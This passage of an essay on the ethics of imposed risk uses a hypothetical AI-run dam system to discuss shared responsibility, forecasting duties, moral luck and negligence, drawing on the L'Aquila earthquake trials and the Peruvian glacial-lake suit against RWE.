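| Engineers | Help to create the risk, belong to a profession, understand the system | Repair it, report its dangers, and refuse to certify it if it is unsafe |
| Regulator | Holds the office and can stop the launch | Have the forecast checked, and withhold the licence if necessary |
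| Residents | Bear the risk and have little power over it | Heed warnings and look after those in their care |
| Passer-by | Knows about the forecast | Make sure somebody with power has seen it |

### Imposing a risk and coming to the rescue

The probability of the flood affects the operator's duty differently from the passer-by's. For the operator, a higher probability makes Release harder to justify, and what it would lose by waiting hardly matters. Avoiding a $5 million loss from the delay, for example, does not excuse a 37.5 percent chance of drowning 10,000 people.

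The passer-by's duty depends on how much her help would change the probability and how much she would have to give up to provide it. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a call from her would get the launch stopped. The call would save 37.5 lives in expectation (0.375 × 0.01 × 10,000) and takes ten minutes, so she ought to make it. If she could have the same effect only by giving up her job and campaigning in the valley for a year, most people would admire her for doing so without thinking she had to. A strict utilitarian would disagree, since 37.5 lives are worth more than a year of anyone's career.

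Doubt also affects the two duties differently. In Peter Singer's famous example, someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning and must wade in, even though it will ruin her clothes. If she can't tell whether the shape in the water is a child or a log, she should at least go and look. Doubt gives the operator a reason to investigate too, but also a reason to wait, because the operator can't switch the system on and investigate afterwards.

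### Many hands

Suppose 47 engineers each leave one small flaw in the system, and each flaw has an independent 1 percent chance of causing the great flood. The chance that at least one of them causes it is

1 − 0.99⁴⁷ ≈ 0.376

which is almost exactly the corrected estimate for Release. Yet each engineer can truthfully say that her flaw is no more dangerous than the whole system would be after Repair.

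This is an example of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of attributing responsibility when many people take part in an activity. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist think the problem has become more prominent partly because people's actions often contribute only a risk of harm. AI systems involve even more people. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, find that responsibility for AI agents that break into computer systems is spread across users, the companies that make the models, the developers who build tools around them, and others.

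One response is to hold the group itself responsible. Peter French has argued that companies and governments can be moral agents, while Seumas Miller thinks a group's responsibility is always just the responsibility of its members. Whoever is right, saying that "the operator" is responsible doesn't settle what any of the engineers should do before the launch.

Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist discuss three more practical remedies: encouraging responsibility as a virtue, agreeing on a procedure for distributing responsibilities, and designing better institutions. In the dam case, a conscientious engineer would ask what her flaw adds to everyone else's. That isn't enough, because all 47 engineers may be conscientious and still assume that somebody else is adding up the risks. A procedure could give one engineer the job of keeping the total, and the institution could block any launch without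 her signature.

The duty to warn has a similar problem. If 100 people have read the report and each has a 5 percent chance of calling the regulator, the chance that nobody calls is 0.6 percent. If each reader's chance of calling drops to 1 percent because she expects the others to call, the chance that nobody calls rises to about 37 percent. A second call wastes only ten minutes, so expecting someone else to call is a poor reason not to.

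### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

The operator might say that if it refuses to launch the system, the government will give the dams to a contractor with a worse system. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1970s essay, considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says that somebody else will do the work if he doesn't. AI companies often argue this way too.

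People who use this argument tend to claim both that abstaining changes nothing and that taking part lowers the total risk. These claims can't both be true, because if the result would be the same without the operator, the operator isn't reducing the risk.

To show that abstaining changes nothing, the operator needs evidence that a replacement is available and would do the same thing just as soon. This is often doubtful. Todd (2015), in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, points out that when someone turns down a skilled job, it often goes unfilled because there is no suitable substitute. Even when there is one, Todd (2012) argues in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, that person usually leaves another post, which starts a chain of replacements. The contractor's best engineers may have to leave another valley to work in this one. Refusals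 can also spread. Teaching notes from Pomona College (2021) on Glover's essay describe "spirals", in which an action that seems to make no difference makes one by influencing other people.

The claim that taking part lowers the risk requires different evidence. The operator has to show that the contractor would probably take over, that the contractor's system is more dangerous, and that taking part would keep the contractor out. Suppose the contractor's system has a 60 percent chance of flooding the valley.

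| Situation | Risk if the operator abstains | Risk if it chooses Release |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor would certainly take over, and Release prevents this | 60 percent | 37.5 percent |
| There is an even chance that the contractor would take over, and Release prevents this | 30 percent | 37.5 percent |
| The contractor will run some of the dams whatever the operator does | 60 percent | 75 percent |

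The last figure assumes that the two systems control different dams and fail independently (1 − 0.625 × 0.4). If Release keeps the contractor out, it lowers the risk only when the contractor would otherwise have more than a 62.5 percent chance of taking over. The operator is a poor judge of that chance because it profits from a high estimate. Even if the operator is right about the contractor, it has shown only that Release is better than abstaining. If the government would wait a year for Repair, the argument doesn't support Release.

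People who take part in something bad sometimes make it less bad. Oskar Schindler ran factories for the German war effort and used them to protect his Jewish workers. He could point to what he did differently from whoever would have replaced him, and the operator should be able to do the same.

Even if it can, and the contractor really would take over, many non-consequentialists would say that the operator's own part matters. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* observes that nearly everyone who has tortured people for a repressive regime could say that somebody else would have done it, and that didn't make it permissible. Bernard Williams gave the example of George, a chemist who is offered a job in a weapons laboratory and knows that a more enthusiastic rival will take it if he refuses. A utilitarian would tell George to accept, but Williams thought this overlooks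 the special responsibility each person has for what he himself does.

We can put this reply in numbers, though Williams wouldn't have. If the operator counts deaths it causes as twice as bad as deaths it fails to prevent, its own 37.5 percent risk counts as 75 percent. That is worse than the contractor's 60 percent, so the operator must refuse. It would have to take part if the contractor's system were certain to flood the valley. An absolutist would refuse even then, though the residents might object to the greater risk.

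Fairness can also be a reason to abstain. The Pomona notes raise the idea that it is sometimes unfair not to do one's part, even when doing it makes no difference. If every other operator has agreed to wait until such systems are safe, one that goes ahead takes advantage of their restraint.

### What the forecast permits people to do to others

Suppose the operator ignores the forecast and the regulator does nothing. May the passer-by break into the control room, or threaten the official who is about to launch the system? Expected deaths are only one of the things that matter when someone uses force to protect others, so she might not be justified even though 3,750 expected deaths seem to outweigh a broken lock or a frightened official.

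Force must be necessary, meaning nothing less harmful would work. A 37.5 percent risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 0.4 percent a month, which leaves time to go to the courts, the newspapers and the residents, unlike a case where someone is already aiming a revolver at a sleeping man.

Force must also be proportionate to the harm it is likely to prevent. The passer-by has to discount the 3,750 deaths by the chance that her action would work, and the operator could probably replace the damaged equipment within weeks. It is also harder to justify harming someone who isn't responsible for the danger, and the official she threatens at the switch may never have seen the report.

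Even if a passer-by believes that force is necessary and proportionate, she lacks the authority to decide this for everyone. Suppose 200 people read the report, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly concluding that sabotage is needed to save the valley. The chance that at least one of them does is about 87 percent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the person who acts is likely to be whoever has made the biggest mistake. A court or regulator can hear the operator's side, have someone check the model, and answer for the decision afterwards. The passer-by can publish the report, protest or sue, but an estimate doesn't entitle her to use force.

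Public authorities may use coercion, but theirs must also be necessary and proportionate, and it matters who bears the burden. Withholding a licence stops the operator from endangering others without denying it anything it had a right to do. Forcing residents to leave their homes burdens people who have done nothing wrong, so it requires a stronger forecast or a more immediate danger. Locking up an engineer because a model predicts that she will launch the system would be even harder to justify, since she could still decide not to. Nozick thought that when a ban on risky activity puts people at a disadvantage, those who benefit from the ban should compensate them.

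Authorities must also consider the harm done by false alarms. Suppose they evacuate the valley whenever the chance of a flood in the coming week reaches 1 percent. About 99 in 100 evacuations will be unnecessary. Even if each one leads to the deaths of two frail patients, the policy looks worthwhile, because each evacuation prevents 100 deaths in expectation. But if half the residents stop obeying the order after many false alarms, the next flood will kill 5,000 people who would once have left. It may be better to tell people how high the risk is each time, and reserve compulsory evacuation for the weeks when the risk is highest.

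### How sure forecasters need to be

On the traditional view, scientists establish how large a risk is, and governments and managers decide what to do about it. The modellers' only duty would then be to get the number right, without letting their values affect it.

The philosopher Richard Rudner challenged this view in 1953. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He said it would be interesting to know how much certainty the Manhattan Project's scientists had required that their bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

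Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Heather Douglas, who has done much to revive Rudner's argument, thinks scientists have the same responsibility as anyone else to consider what their errors might cause. By convention, many scientists report an effect only if evidence at least that strong would appear less than 5 percent of the time if there were no effect. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist cite Carl Cranor's point that this convention treats false alarms as worse than missed dangers. That may suit research meant to add to a body of knowledge, but it is a poor rule for checking a dam, where a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm.

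Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide how to act on them, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. The same vaccine might be given to a child or to a monkey, and no single decision to accept that it is safe would suit both the doctor and the vet. If both know the probability that it is safe, each can decide how much risk to take. Similarly, the modellers can report 70 percent without deciding whether that is too dangerous.

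Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, and so has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. Jeffrey can answer that the scientist is only reporting her confidence, which doesn't involve accepting any hypothesis.

Douglas's reply is stronger. Scientists make many choices before they have any probability to report, and each choice can lead to error. In her example, different pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about how many showed cancer. A pathologist has to classify a borderline slide one way or the other. Assumptions about the effects of low doses matter even more. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist report that Canadian and American authorities used the same data on dioxin but different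 assumptions about low doses, and arrived at limits that differed by a factor of 1,000.

The modellers in the dam case make such choices too. Suppose they simulate the repaired system 1,000 times, and ten runs end in the flood, but another 20 stop early because the software crashes. The estimated risk is 1 percent if they count the crashed runs as safe and 3 percent if they count them as floods. Repair has a higher expected value than Never only if the risk is below 1.8 percent, so a technical choice that the officials may never hear about could decide the policy.

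The modellers should report both figures in this case, as a defender of Jeffrey would say, but a large simulation involves thousands of such choices, and nobody could use a report that listed the result of every combination. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist conclude that scientists and decision-makers should share responsibility for these value judgements. The modellers could ask the officials about the choices that affect the decision, and say which way they leaned on the others. If the modellers lean towards caution without saying so, the officials may add their own safety margin and allow for the same risk twice.

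### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect the event it describes. Suppose the modellers publish a 37.5 percent risk of flooding, and the frightened night staff watch the gates more closely, which lowers the true risk. The sociologist Robert Merton called a forecast that prevents its own fulfilment a "suicidal prophecy". He also described the opposite case, in which a rumour that a bank is failing makes depositors withdraw their money, causing the bank to fail.

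It might seem that the modellers could never publish an accurate figure, because people would always react to it. But they can sometimes allow for the reaction. Let *p* be the published risk, and suppose that the true risk after publication is 0.375 × (1 − *p*), so that a more alarming figure makes the staff more careful. If the modellers publish 37.5 percent, the true risk falls to about 23 percent, and their forecast is too high. To be accurate, *p* has to satisfy

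*p* = 0.375 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* ≈ 0.27. If they publish 27 percent, the staff will react just enough to make it true. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a figure exists as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast.

Officials often react abruptly, however. Suppose the operator cancels the launch only if the published risk is above 2 percent. Any figure the modellers publish will then be wrong, because a figure above 2 percent stops the launch and removes the risk, while a figure of 2 percent or less lets the launch go ahead with a risk of 37.5 percent.

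The solution is to publish a conditional forecast, such as "If the operator chooses Release, the risk is 37.5 percent." Cancelling the launch doesn't make this forecast false. Conditional forecasts are also more useful because officials need to know what would happen under each option.

Forecasters may be tempted to choose a number for its effect, exaggerating a risk to get officials to act or playing it down to prevent panic. Either way, they take a decision away from the people who are supposed to make it, and once people suspect this, they have reason to ignore the next forecast.

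### The L'Aquila trials

Forecasters can affect how many people an earthquake kills, even though they can't prevent it. At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April 2009, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 hit the Italian town of L'Aquila and killed 309 people. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and a local technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, had predicted that a large earthquake was imminent. On 31 March, the day after a tremor of magnitude 4, experts from the government's Major Risks Commission met in the town.

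Kurtz (2014) notes in *Italian Scientists' Convictions for Not Predicting Earthquake Reversed* that the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department was recorded describing the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public. Before the meeting, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said in a television interview that the tremors were a good sign because they released energy that might otherwise have produced a bigger earthquake. According to DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*, people heard that there was "no danger".

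The discussion at the meeting itself was more guarded. Its main conclusion, according to Eos, was that a major earthquake was unlikely but that nobody could rule one out. However, the minutes also contained reassuring statements, including one that the tremors were extremely unlikely to grow stronger within the same sequence.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter. In October 2012, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison because they had assessed the risk badly and given the public incomplete and ambiguous information. Billi accepted that the earthquake was unpredictable. But he reasoned that if scientists can't predict earthquakes, they can't predict the absence of one either, so the defendants had no basis for sounding so certain. Many scientists protested that the court had punished the experts for failing to predict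 an earthquake, but Scotti shows in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* that this was a misunderstanding.

Billi also had to find that the defendants' words had caused deaths. Relatives testified about what the victims used to do after a tremor, whether the victims had heard the results of the meeting, and what they did afterwards. He concluded that some of them had stopped taking their usual precautions and stayed indoors because of the reassurance. He did not hold the defendants liable for every death. One elderly woman used to sleep near her door when the ground shook, but her roof collapsed so suddenly that this wouldn't have saved her.

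In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six experts and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. It convicted him over 13 deaths and cleared him over 16, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Cartlidge (2015), in *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*, summarises the court's reasons. The judges agreed that official reassurance had kept some of the victims indoors, but they blamed only De Bernardinis for it. They thought the law defined the commission's duties too vaguely for a court to convict the experts of neglecting them, so the experts should be judged on whether they had followed the science of the time. In the judges' view, they had, because in 2009 there was no reason to think that the tremors made a large earthquake more likely.

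The seismologist Francesco Mulargia, a member of the commission when the judges published their reasons, called that view of the tremors "scientifically false". He said a series of small tremors doesn't lead to a major earthquake 99 times out of 100, but is still an important warning sign.

The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest appeal court, upheld the six acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction on 20 November 2015. Domenico Notaro analyses its reasoning in Amato, Amato and colleagues' *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (2017). In an earlier case about a deadly landslide, the court had expected officials to plan for the most destructive event possible, but it now accepted limits on how destructive an event they must foresee. It also held that the criminal law can require people to guard against harms that are a concrete possibility in a well-defined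 situation, but not against wholly uncertain ones. Notaro doubts that judges can draw this line reliably when the science is as unsettled as it is for earthquakes. He also thinks criminal law is badly suited to the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to an organisation's failure.

Mulargia's figure helps to explain why the reassurance did so much damage. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of a major earthquake, evacuating a whole town may not be worthwhile. But spending a night outdoors after a strong tremor is a small burden for a family, and some families in L'Aquila already did this habitually. To decide for themselves, they needed to know that the danger was small but real, even if no one could predict the earthquake. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist say that when such decisions belong to individuals, the government is responsible for informing people as fully and accurately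 as it can, and should not try to convince them that a risk is acceptable.

It is harder to say what the experts owed the town. *Deciding (or not) on the acceptable level of seismic risk* (Di Bucci, Dolce and Savadori, 2019) argues that politicians are supposed to decide how much risk a community should accept but often fail to. Mauro Dolce was one of the acquitted experts, so this view is not neutral, but it is plausible. When nobody has set an acceptable level of risk, people may take an expert's "unlikely" to mean "safe".

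During the meeting, the commission's vice president mentioned the idea that small tremors release dangerous energy, and none of the others challenged it. Billi held this against them, but the appeal judges said the scientists couldn't be accountable for something they never discussed. That may be a good reason not to send them to prison, but it doesn't settle what they should have done. If De Bernardinis's counterpart in the valley said on television that the simulation showed no danger, the modellers ought to correct him in public, because they would know he was wrong and the residents would have no way to tell.

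## Blame and liability after the event

Ten years after the decision, everybody will know whether the valley flooded and will judge the officials with that knowledge. Suppose four valleys have the same dams, AI system and forecast, and each has one official who decides.

| Official | Choice | What happened | Probability of this beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Release | The great flood came | 37.5 percent |
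| Ben | Release | No great flood | 62.5 percent |
| Clara | Repair | No great flood | 99 percent |
| Dan | Repair | The great flood came | 1 percent |

If duty depends on the evidence, Ana and Ben chose wrongly, and Clara and Dan chose rightly. But people usually get angry about results, so Ana and Dan would face an inquiry, and probably nobody would question Ben.

### Two officials who made the same choice

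Ana and Ben read the same report and signed the same order. Their cases differ only in the weather and how the software responded to it, which neither of them controlled. If people deserve blame only for what they control, these two deserve the same amount. Yet 10,000 people are dead in Ana's valley, and it is hard to believe that their deaths make no difference to how much blame she deserves.

This is the problem of moral luck, which Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel set out in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel's example is a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself far more than if the road had stayed empty, though his negligence is the same. Nagel doubted that we could solve the problem just by ignoring results, because luck also affects which choices people face and what characters they have. An official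 in a fifth valley might also have chosen Release if anyone had offered her the system.

W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who talks himself into trusting an unsound ship. In a second version of the story, the ship arrives safely. Clifford says, in a passage quoted by the Prindle Institute (2020), that the owner is just as guilty in this version and "would only have been not found out". Michael Zimmerman defends a similar view. He grants that someone like Ana is responsible for more things than someone like Ben, since she is responsible for the deaths as well as the decision, but he denies that she is more to blame.

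People who hold this view can explain why it feels wrong. We rarely know what somebody was thinking until a disaster leads us to find out. The flood is also evidence that the simulation was sound. The officials gave it an even chance of being sound, with a 70 percent risk of flooding if it was and 5 percent if it wasn't. After a flood, the probability that it was sound rises to 93 percent (0.35 / 0.375), and after ten dry years it falls to 24 percent (0.15 / 0.625). Ana and Ben took the same gamble, but this difference makes it easy to think that Ana's was bigger.

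Williams thought the result matters even when nobody is at fault. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel something that a bystander doesn't, which Williams called "agent-regret". We would think less of a driver who shrugged and said that he had been driving carefully. Susan Wolf, another philosopher, describes a virtue of accepting responsibility for the effects of our actions, including those we are not to blame for.

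This suggests a way to keep both intuitions. Ana and Ben chose equally badly, so they deserve equal criticism for the choice. But Ana must also answer for 10,000 deaths, and she owes the surviving relatives an account, an apology and whatever repair is possible. Ben owes nobody these things because his flood never came. Dan chose correctly and has no wrongdoing to confess, but he still owes an account and help.

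Punishment is harder to divide in this way, because most legal systems punish recklessness much more severely when it kills someone. The philosopher David Lewis suggested in 1989 that we could see this as a lottery. If a court gives 16 years in prison for a flood and nothing for a dry decade, Ana and Ben both face a 37.5 percent chance of 16 years, which is an expected sentence of six years. They receive the same punishment, which is exposure to that risk. Lewis wasn't sure that such a lottery is just, but it does at least show that unequal sentences needn't imply unequal guilt.

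### What the official has to have known

Ana's choice was wrong, but whether she is to blame also depends on what she knew. Consider four versions of her.

- She read the report, believed it and switched the system on. This is recklessness.
- An engineer told her that the report contained something alarming, and she left it unopened so that she could later say she hadn't seen it. This is wilful ignorance.
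- The report arrived with a pile of routine papers, and it never occurred to her to look. This is negligence, if a careful official would have looked.
- The modellers hid the report and forged reassuring test results. She has an excuse.

Lawyers often treat wilful ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully ignorant of a fact only if they believe it is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Suppose two people each avoid reading a risk report before approving a launch. The one who would have stopped the launch after reading it seems less bad than the one who would have gone ahead anyway, but both chose to risk other people's lives without finding out how large the risk was.

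Negligence is more puzzling. In a close parallel discussed by Holly Smith in 1983, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He doesn't know of the danger, though his medical journal recently described it in an issue he hasn't read. He was doing his best for the baby when he turned on the oxygen, so it is unclear whether he is to blame for the injury or only for not reading the journal.

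Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen answer by tracing blame backwards. Their argument, applied to an official who never opened the report, runs as follows.

1. She launched the system in ignorance of the danger, so she is to blame for launching it only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. She is to blame for her ignorance only if she is to blame for something earlier that led to it, such as not opening the report.
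3. If she didn't realise that she ought to open it, she was ignorant of that too, and the question moves back another step.
4. It stops only at a moment when she knew that she was doing wrong and did it anyway.

If there was no such moment, she isn't to blame for anything that followed. Rosen adds that we can rarely be confident there was one, so we should be much less confident when we blame people.

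George Sher rejects this conclusion in his book *Who Knew?* (2009). In one example, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A crisis there distracts her, and she forgets the dog for hours. She never decided to take a risk, yet most people would blame her. Sher thinks we may blame people when their own attitudes and habits of mind keep them from noticing something they should have noticed. The obvious objection is that she couldn't control what came to mind. William FitzPatrick takes a position in between. He holds that people are to blame for their ignorance if it results from faults such as laziness or arrogance and they could reasonably have been expected to do better.

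The dispute matters less for officials than for parents. Someone who takes a job running dams accepts a duty to read safety reports, and if she skips them for a year, she will probably notice that she is failing in it. Institutions can make this more likely by requiring officials to sign a statement that they have read the report before they can launch the system. To launch it, an official who hasn't read the report must then either read it or knowingly lie. But some officials will still be carelessly and sincerely confident. On the tracing view, such an official would be blameless for 10,000 deaths, which is a strong reason to doubt the view.

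### Reading the report and disbelieving it

An official might say that she read the report but honestly thought it was wrong. Clifford's shipowner was sincere too. In the lines that The Marginalian (2017) quotes, Clifford says the owner's sincerity doesn't excuse him, because the evidence didn't entitle him to his belief and he had knowingly talked himself into it. The shipowner is to blame even on Rosen and Zimmerman's strict view, because he had doubts and chose to stifle them.

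Disbelief can still be a good excuse. Suppose an official asks two independent teams to check the simulation. Both find the same programming error, and both conclude from tests of the system itself that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. She then chooses Release, and the valley floods because of a defect that none of the tests could have revealed. She had a right to her belief, and her position is like Dan's.

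Her excuse is much weaker if she only found an error in the simulation, because that gave her no reason to think the risk was below 2 percent. A colleague's disbelief in the report doesn't help her much either, unless he had looked into it himself.

### Whether a probability is enough for blame

Ana might instead argue that the flood was less likely than not, so the only ground for blaming her is a probability, and a probability alone doesn't justify blame.

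In a 2014 article, *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, Lara Buchak imagines that you leave your phone in a room with two people, Jake and Barbara, and return to find it gone. If men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, you should be quite confident that Jake took it. But it would be wrong to blame him on that basis, and you wouldn't blame him and Barbara in proportion to how likely each is to be guilty. Buchak concludes that blame depends on believing that someone did wrong, and that having a high credence isn't the same as believing.

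Courts have the same difficulty. In a standard example, a bus injures a woman who can't tell which company it belongs to, and one company runs 80 percent of the buses in town. Many people would refuse to make that company pay, though they might accept the word of an eyewitness who is right 80 percent of the time. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher point out that if another company's bus had hit her, the eyewitness would probably have said so, but the market share would have been the same. They think this matters in law mainly because of incentives, since a company can't escape liability by making its drivers more careful if courts decide by market share.

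These examples are about using statistics to decide who did something. Nobody needs statistics to identify Ana, because she signed the order. The 37.5 percent is part of the description of what she did, which was to expose 10,000 people to that probability of death. We can believe outright that she did it, and blame her for it, without any view on whether the flood was likely.

The statistical problem does arise when people disagree about whether a risk was justified. Suppose we are 60 percent confident that Dan's engineers could have made the system safer at little cost. If Buchak is right, this isn't enough to blame him, and it makes no sense to blame him 60 percent as much as we would if we were certain. We should find out more before deciding whether to blame him.

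The problem also arises when nobody can tell which harms a system caused. Imagine a different valley, where about 20 people a year drown in small floods. After an AI system takes over the dams, 50 drown in a year. If nothing else has changed, the system caused about 30 of the deaths. Each death has a 60 percent chance of being one of them, but no family can show that theirs was. A court that accepted statistics as proof and required only that a claim be more likely true than not would let all 50 families win, and the operator would pay for about 20 deaths it didn't cause. If deaths had risen only to 35, the probability would be 43 percent, so every family would lose and the operator would pay nothing for the 15 or so deaths it did cause.

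Some legal scholars would therefore have the operator pay each family in proportion to the probability, or 60 percent of full damages in the first case. The operator then pays the right total, although no family receives exactly what it is owed. This works for damages because money can be divided, but it would be very strange to convict someone of a fraction of a killing.

### How a flood changes the forecast people remember

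Even a fair-minded inquiry has trouble judging what Ana and Dan could have known. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how probable each of four possible outcomes had been. People who weren't told the result put a British victory at about 34 percent, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57 percent, though they were supposed to judge from the same account. Groups told of a different result inflated the probability of that result, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

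Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of hindsight on legal judgements in 1995. In their case, a city had decided not to pay someone to watch a drawbridge, which could become blocked and cause flooding. One group knew only what the city had known and had to say whether the precaution was necessary. Another group also learned that a flood had happened and had to say whether the city had been negligent. Both groups had to apply the same standard, a probability of flooding above 10 percent. Only 24 percent of the first group thought the precaution was necessary, but 57 percent of the second group thought the city was negligent. The researchers explicitly warned a third group against hindsight, and 56 percent of that group still found negligence.

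The outcome of a decision can distort how people judge it, even when everybody agrees on the probability. In experiments by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey in 1988, people rated a surgeon's decision to perform a heart operation with a known death rate of 8 percent. They rated the decision higher if the patient lived, although when asked, they tended to say that the outcome shouldn't count.

A written forecast protects officials against some of this. If Dan's file contains a 1 percent estimate, dated before the launch and independently checked, a jury can't easily convince itself that the danger was obvious. Ana's file is rightly evidence against her.

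But an inquiry should still take the flood into account. Suppose that before the launch there was a 1 percent chance that the engineers had botched Dan's repair, and that a botched repair had a 50 percent chance of causing the great flood, while a good one had only a 0.5 percent chance. The overall chance of the flood was then about 1 percent, the figure in his file. Once the flood has happened, the probability that the engineers botched the repair rises to about 50 percent. This inference is correct and gives good reason to investigate them. But concluding that Dan should have suspected them before the flood would be hindsight bias.

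### A formula for negligence

Courts have long had to decide how much care a foreseeable danger requires. The best-known rule comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour when its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand suggested that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the seriousness of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

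B < P × L

For Ana and Ben, the precaution was the year of repairs. It would have led to 20 deaths in ordinary floods and reduced the risk of the great flood by 36.5 percentage points, from 37.5 percent to 1 percent. The expected saving was therefore

0.365 × 10,000 = 3,650 lives

which is more than 180 times the burden. Repairs would have been worth making for a reduction of only 0.2 points (20 / 10,000), so the verdict doesn't depend on the details of the forecast.

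Under the formula, Dan was negligent to skip a second year of work if it would have cut the remaining risk to a tenth, because it would have saved more lives in expectation than the delay would have lost. But using the repaired system wasn't negligent, because leaving it off for good had a lower expected value.

Hand's rule is expected value in legal form, so anyone who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one will object to it here too. Most American juries never see the formula and instead decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. In practice, the rule also doesn't make Ben liable, because negligence law compensates people for damage and his residents can't show any. Criminal law can still apply to him, since the Model Penal Code, an influential American template, makes it an offence to recklessly put others in danger of death even if nobody is hurt.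 But it treats this as a minor offence compared with reckless killing.

### A glacial lake in Peru

Courts use Hand's rule to decide what somebody should have done before a harm that has already happened. People much less often ask a court to act on a forecast while the harm is still only a possibility. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, did this in 2015. He part-owns a house in Huaraz, a city below a glacial lake called Palcacocha. In 1941 the natural dam holding back the lake broke, and the flood killed several thousand people. Lliuya sued the German energy company RWE, arguing that climate change was melting the glacier and making another flood more likely. He wanted RWE to pay part of the cost of protecting his home, in proportion to its share of global emissions. A court in Essen dismissed the case in 2016, and the Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), a higher regional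 court, rejected his appeal on 28 May 2025.

He relied on a section of the German Civil Code that lets owners demand protection against interference with their property. The judges held that the harm must be probable enough and near enough in time, not merely theoretical, and that the law requires less probability when the threatened interest is more important. They set an outer limit of 30 years, partly because they thought nobody could seriously forecast the state of the lake any further ahead. German flood planning uses floods that come once in 100 years, but the judges considered that a standard for public authorities, not for claims between private parties.

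Two court-appointed experts then estimated the probability. They surveyed the area with drones and built a three-dimensional model of the terrain. Using two independent programs, which they had tested against past events at the lake, they simulated ice falling into the water, and they followed the resulting waves over the dams and down the valley. They found that a flood would reach the house only if at least 1.4 million cubic metres of ice fell in and raised a wave at least 20 metres high. To find out how often that might happen, they fitted a Gumbel distribution, a curve that statisticians use for rare extremes, to the recorded ice falls and slides. It implied one such wave in about 3,000 years, so the probability of at least one in 30 years is

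1 − (1 − 1/3,000)³⁰ ≈ 0.01

or 1 percent. Even then, the water at the house would be about 20 centimetres deep and wouldn't threaten the building.

The judges found this convincing and held that 1 percent was too low, but didn't say what would have been high enough. Lliuya's side wanted to multiply the figure by 2 or 4 to allow for a warming climate, and the judges replied that he would still lose. His own experts had proposed a threshold of about 10 percent. He also cited an earlier case in which a lemonade bottle exploded and damaged someone's eye, where the risk for each bottle was below 0.1 percent. The judges said that case was different because a manufacturer keeps producing bottles, so its small risks add up.

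Another expert, Wilfried Haeberli, had estimated a much higher probability, more than 30 percent, that at least a million cubic metres of rock or ice would fall at the lake within 30 years. He based this on the frequency of large rockfalls in the Alps. The court's experts objected that he hadn't studied the local rock and had doubled the area from which it could fall. With what they considered the right data, his method gave 5.6 percent for such a fall, and much less for damage to the house.

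The objection to Haeberli seems fair, but the accepted figure has a weakness too. The experts had only five recorded events, all since 2003, from which to estimate the frequency of an event that nobody expects to see in 1,000 years. The simulations of the wave were well tested, but the frequency estimate depends on extrapolating a curve far beyond the data. Someone who thought the curve had a 10 percent chance of being badly wrong, and put the risk of flooding at 20 percent if it was, would estimate the total risk at near 3 percent. Since the judges never named a threshold, it is impossible to say whether a 3 percent risk would have changed the result, though it is within the range they had already rejected.

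Although Lliuya lost, the judges accepted much of his legal argument. The Oberlandesgericht Hamm's summary of its recent decisions, *Rechtsprechungsübersicht* (2025), states that the law doesn't in principle exclude an emitter's liability for threatened climate damage, and that the distance between Germany and Peru is irrelevant. It adds that liability depends on whether the result is unlawful, not on whether the conduct was, so RWE's compliance with the law was no defence.

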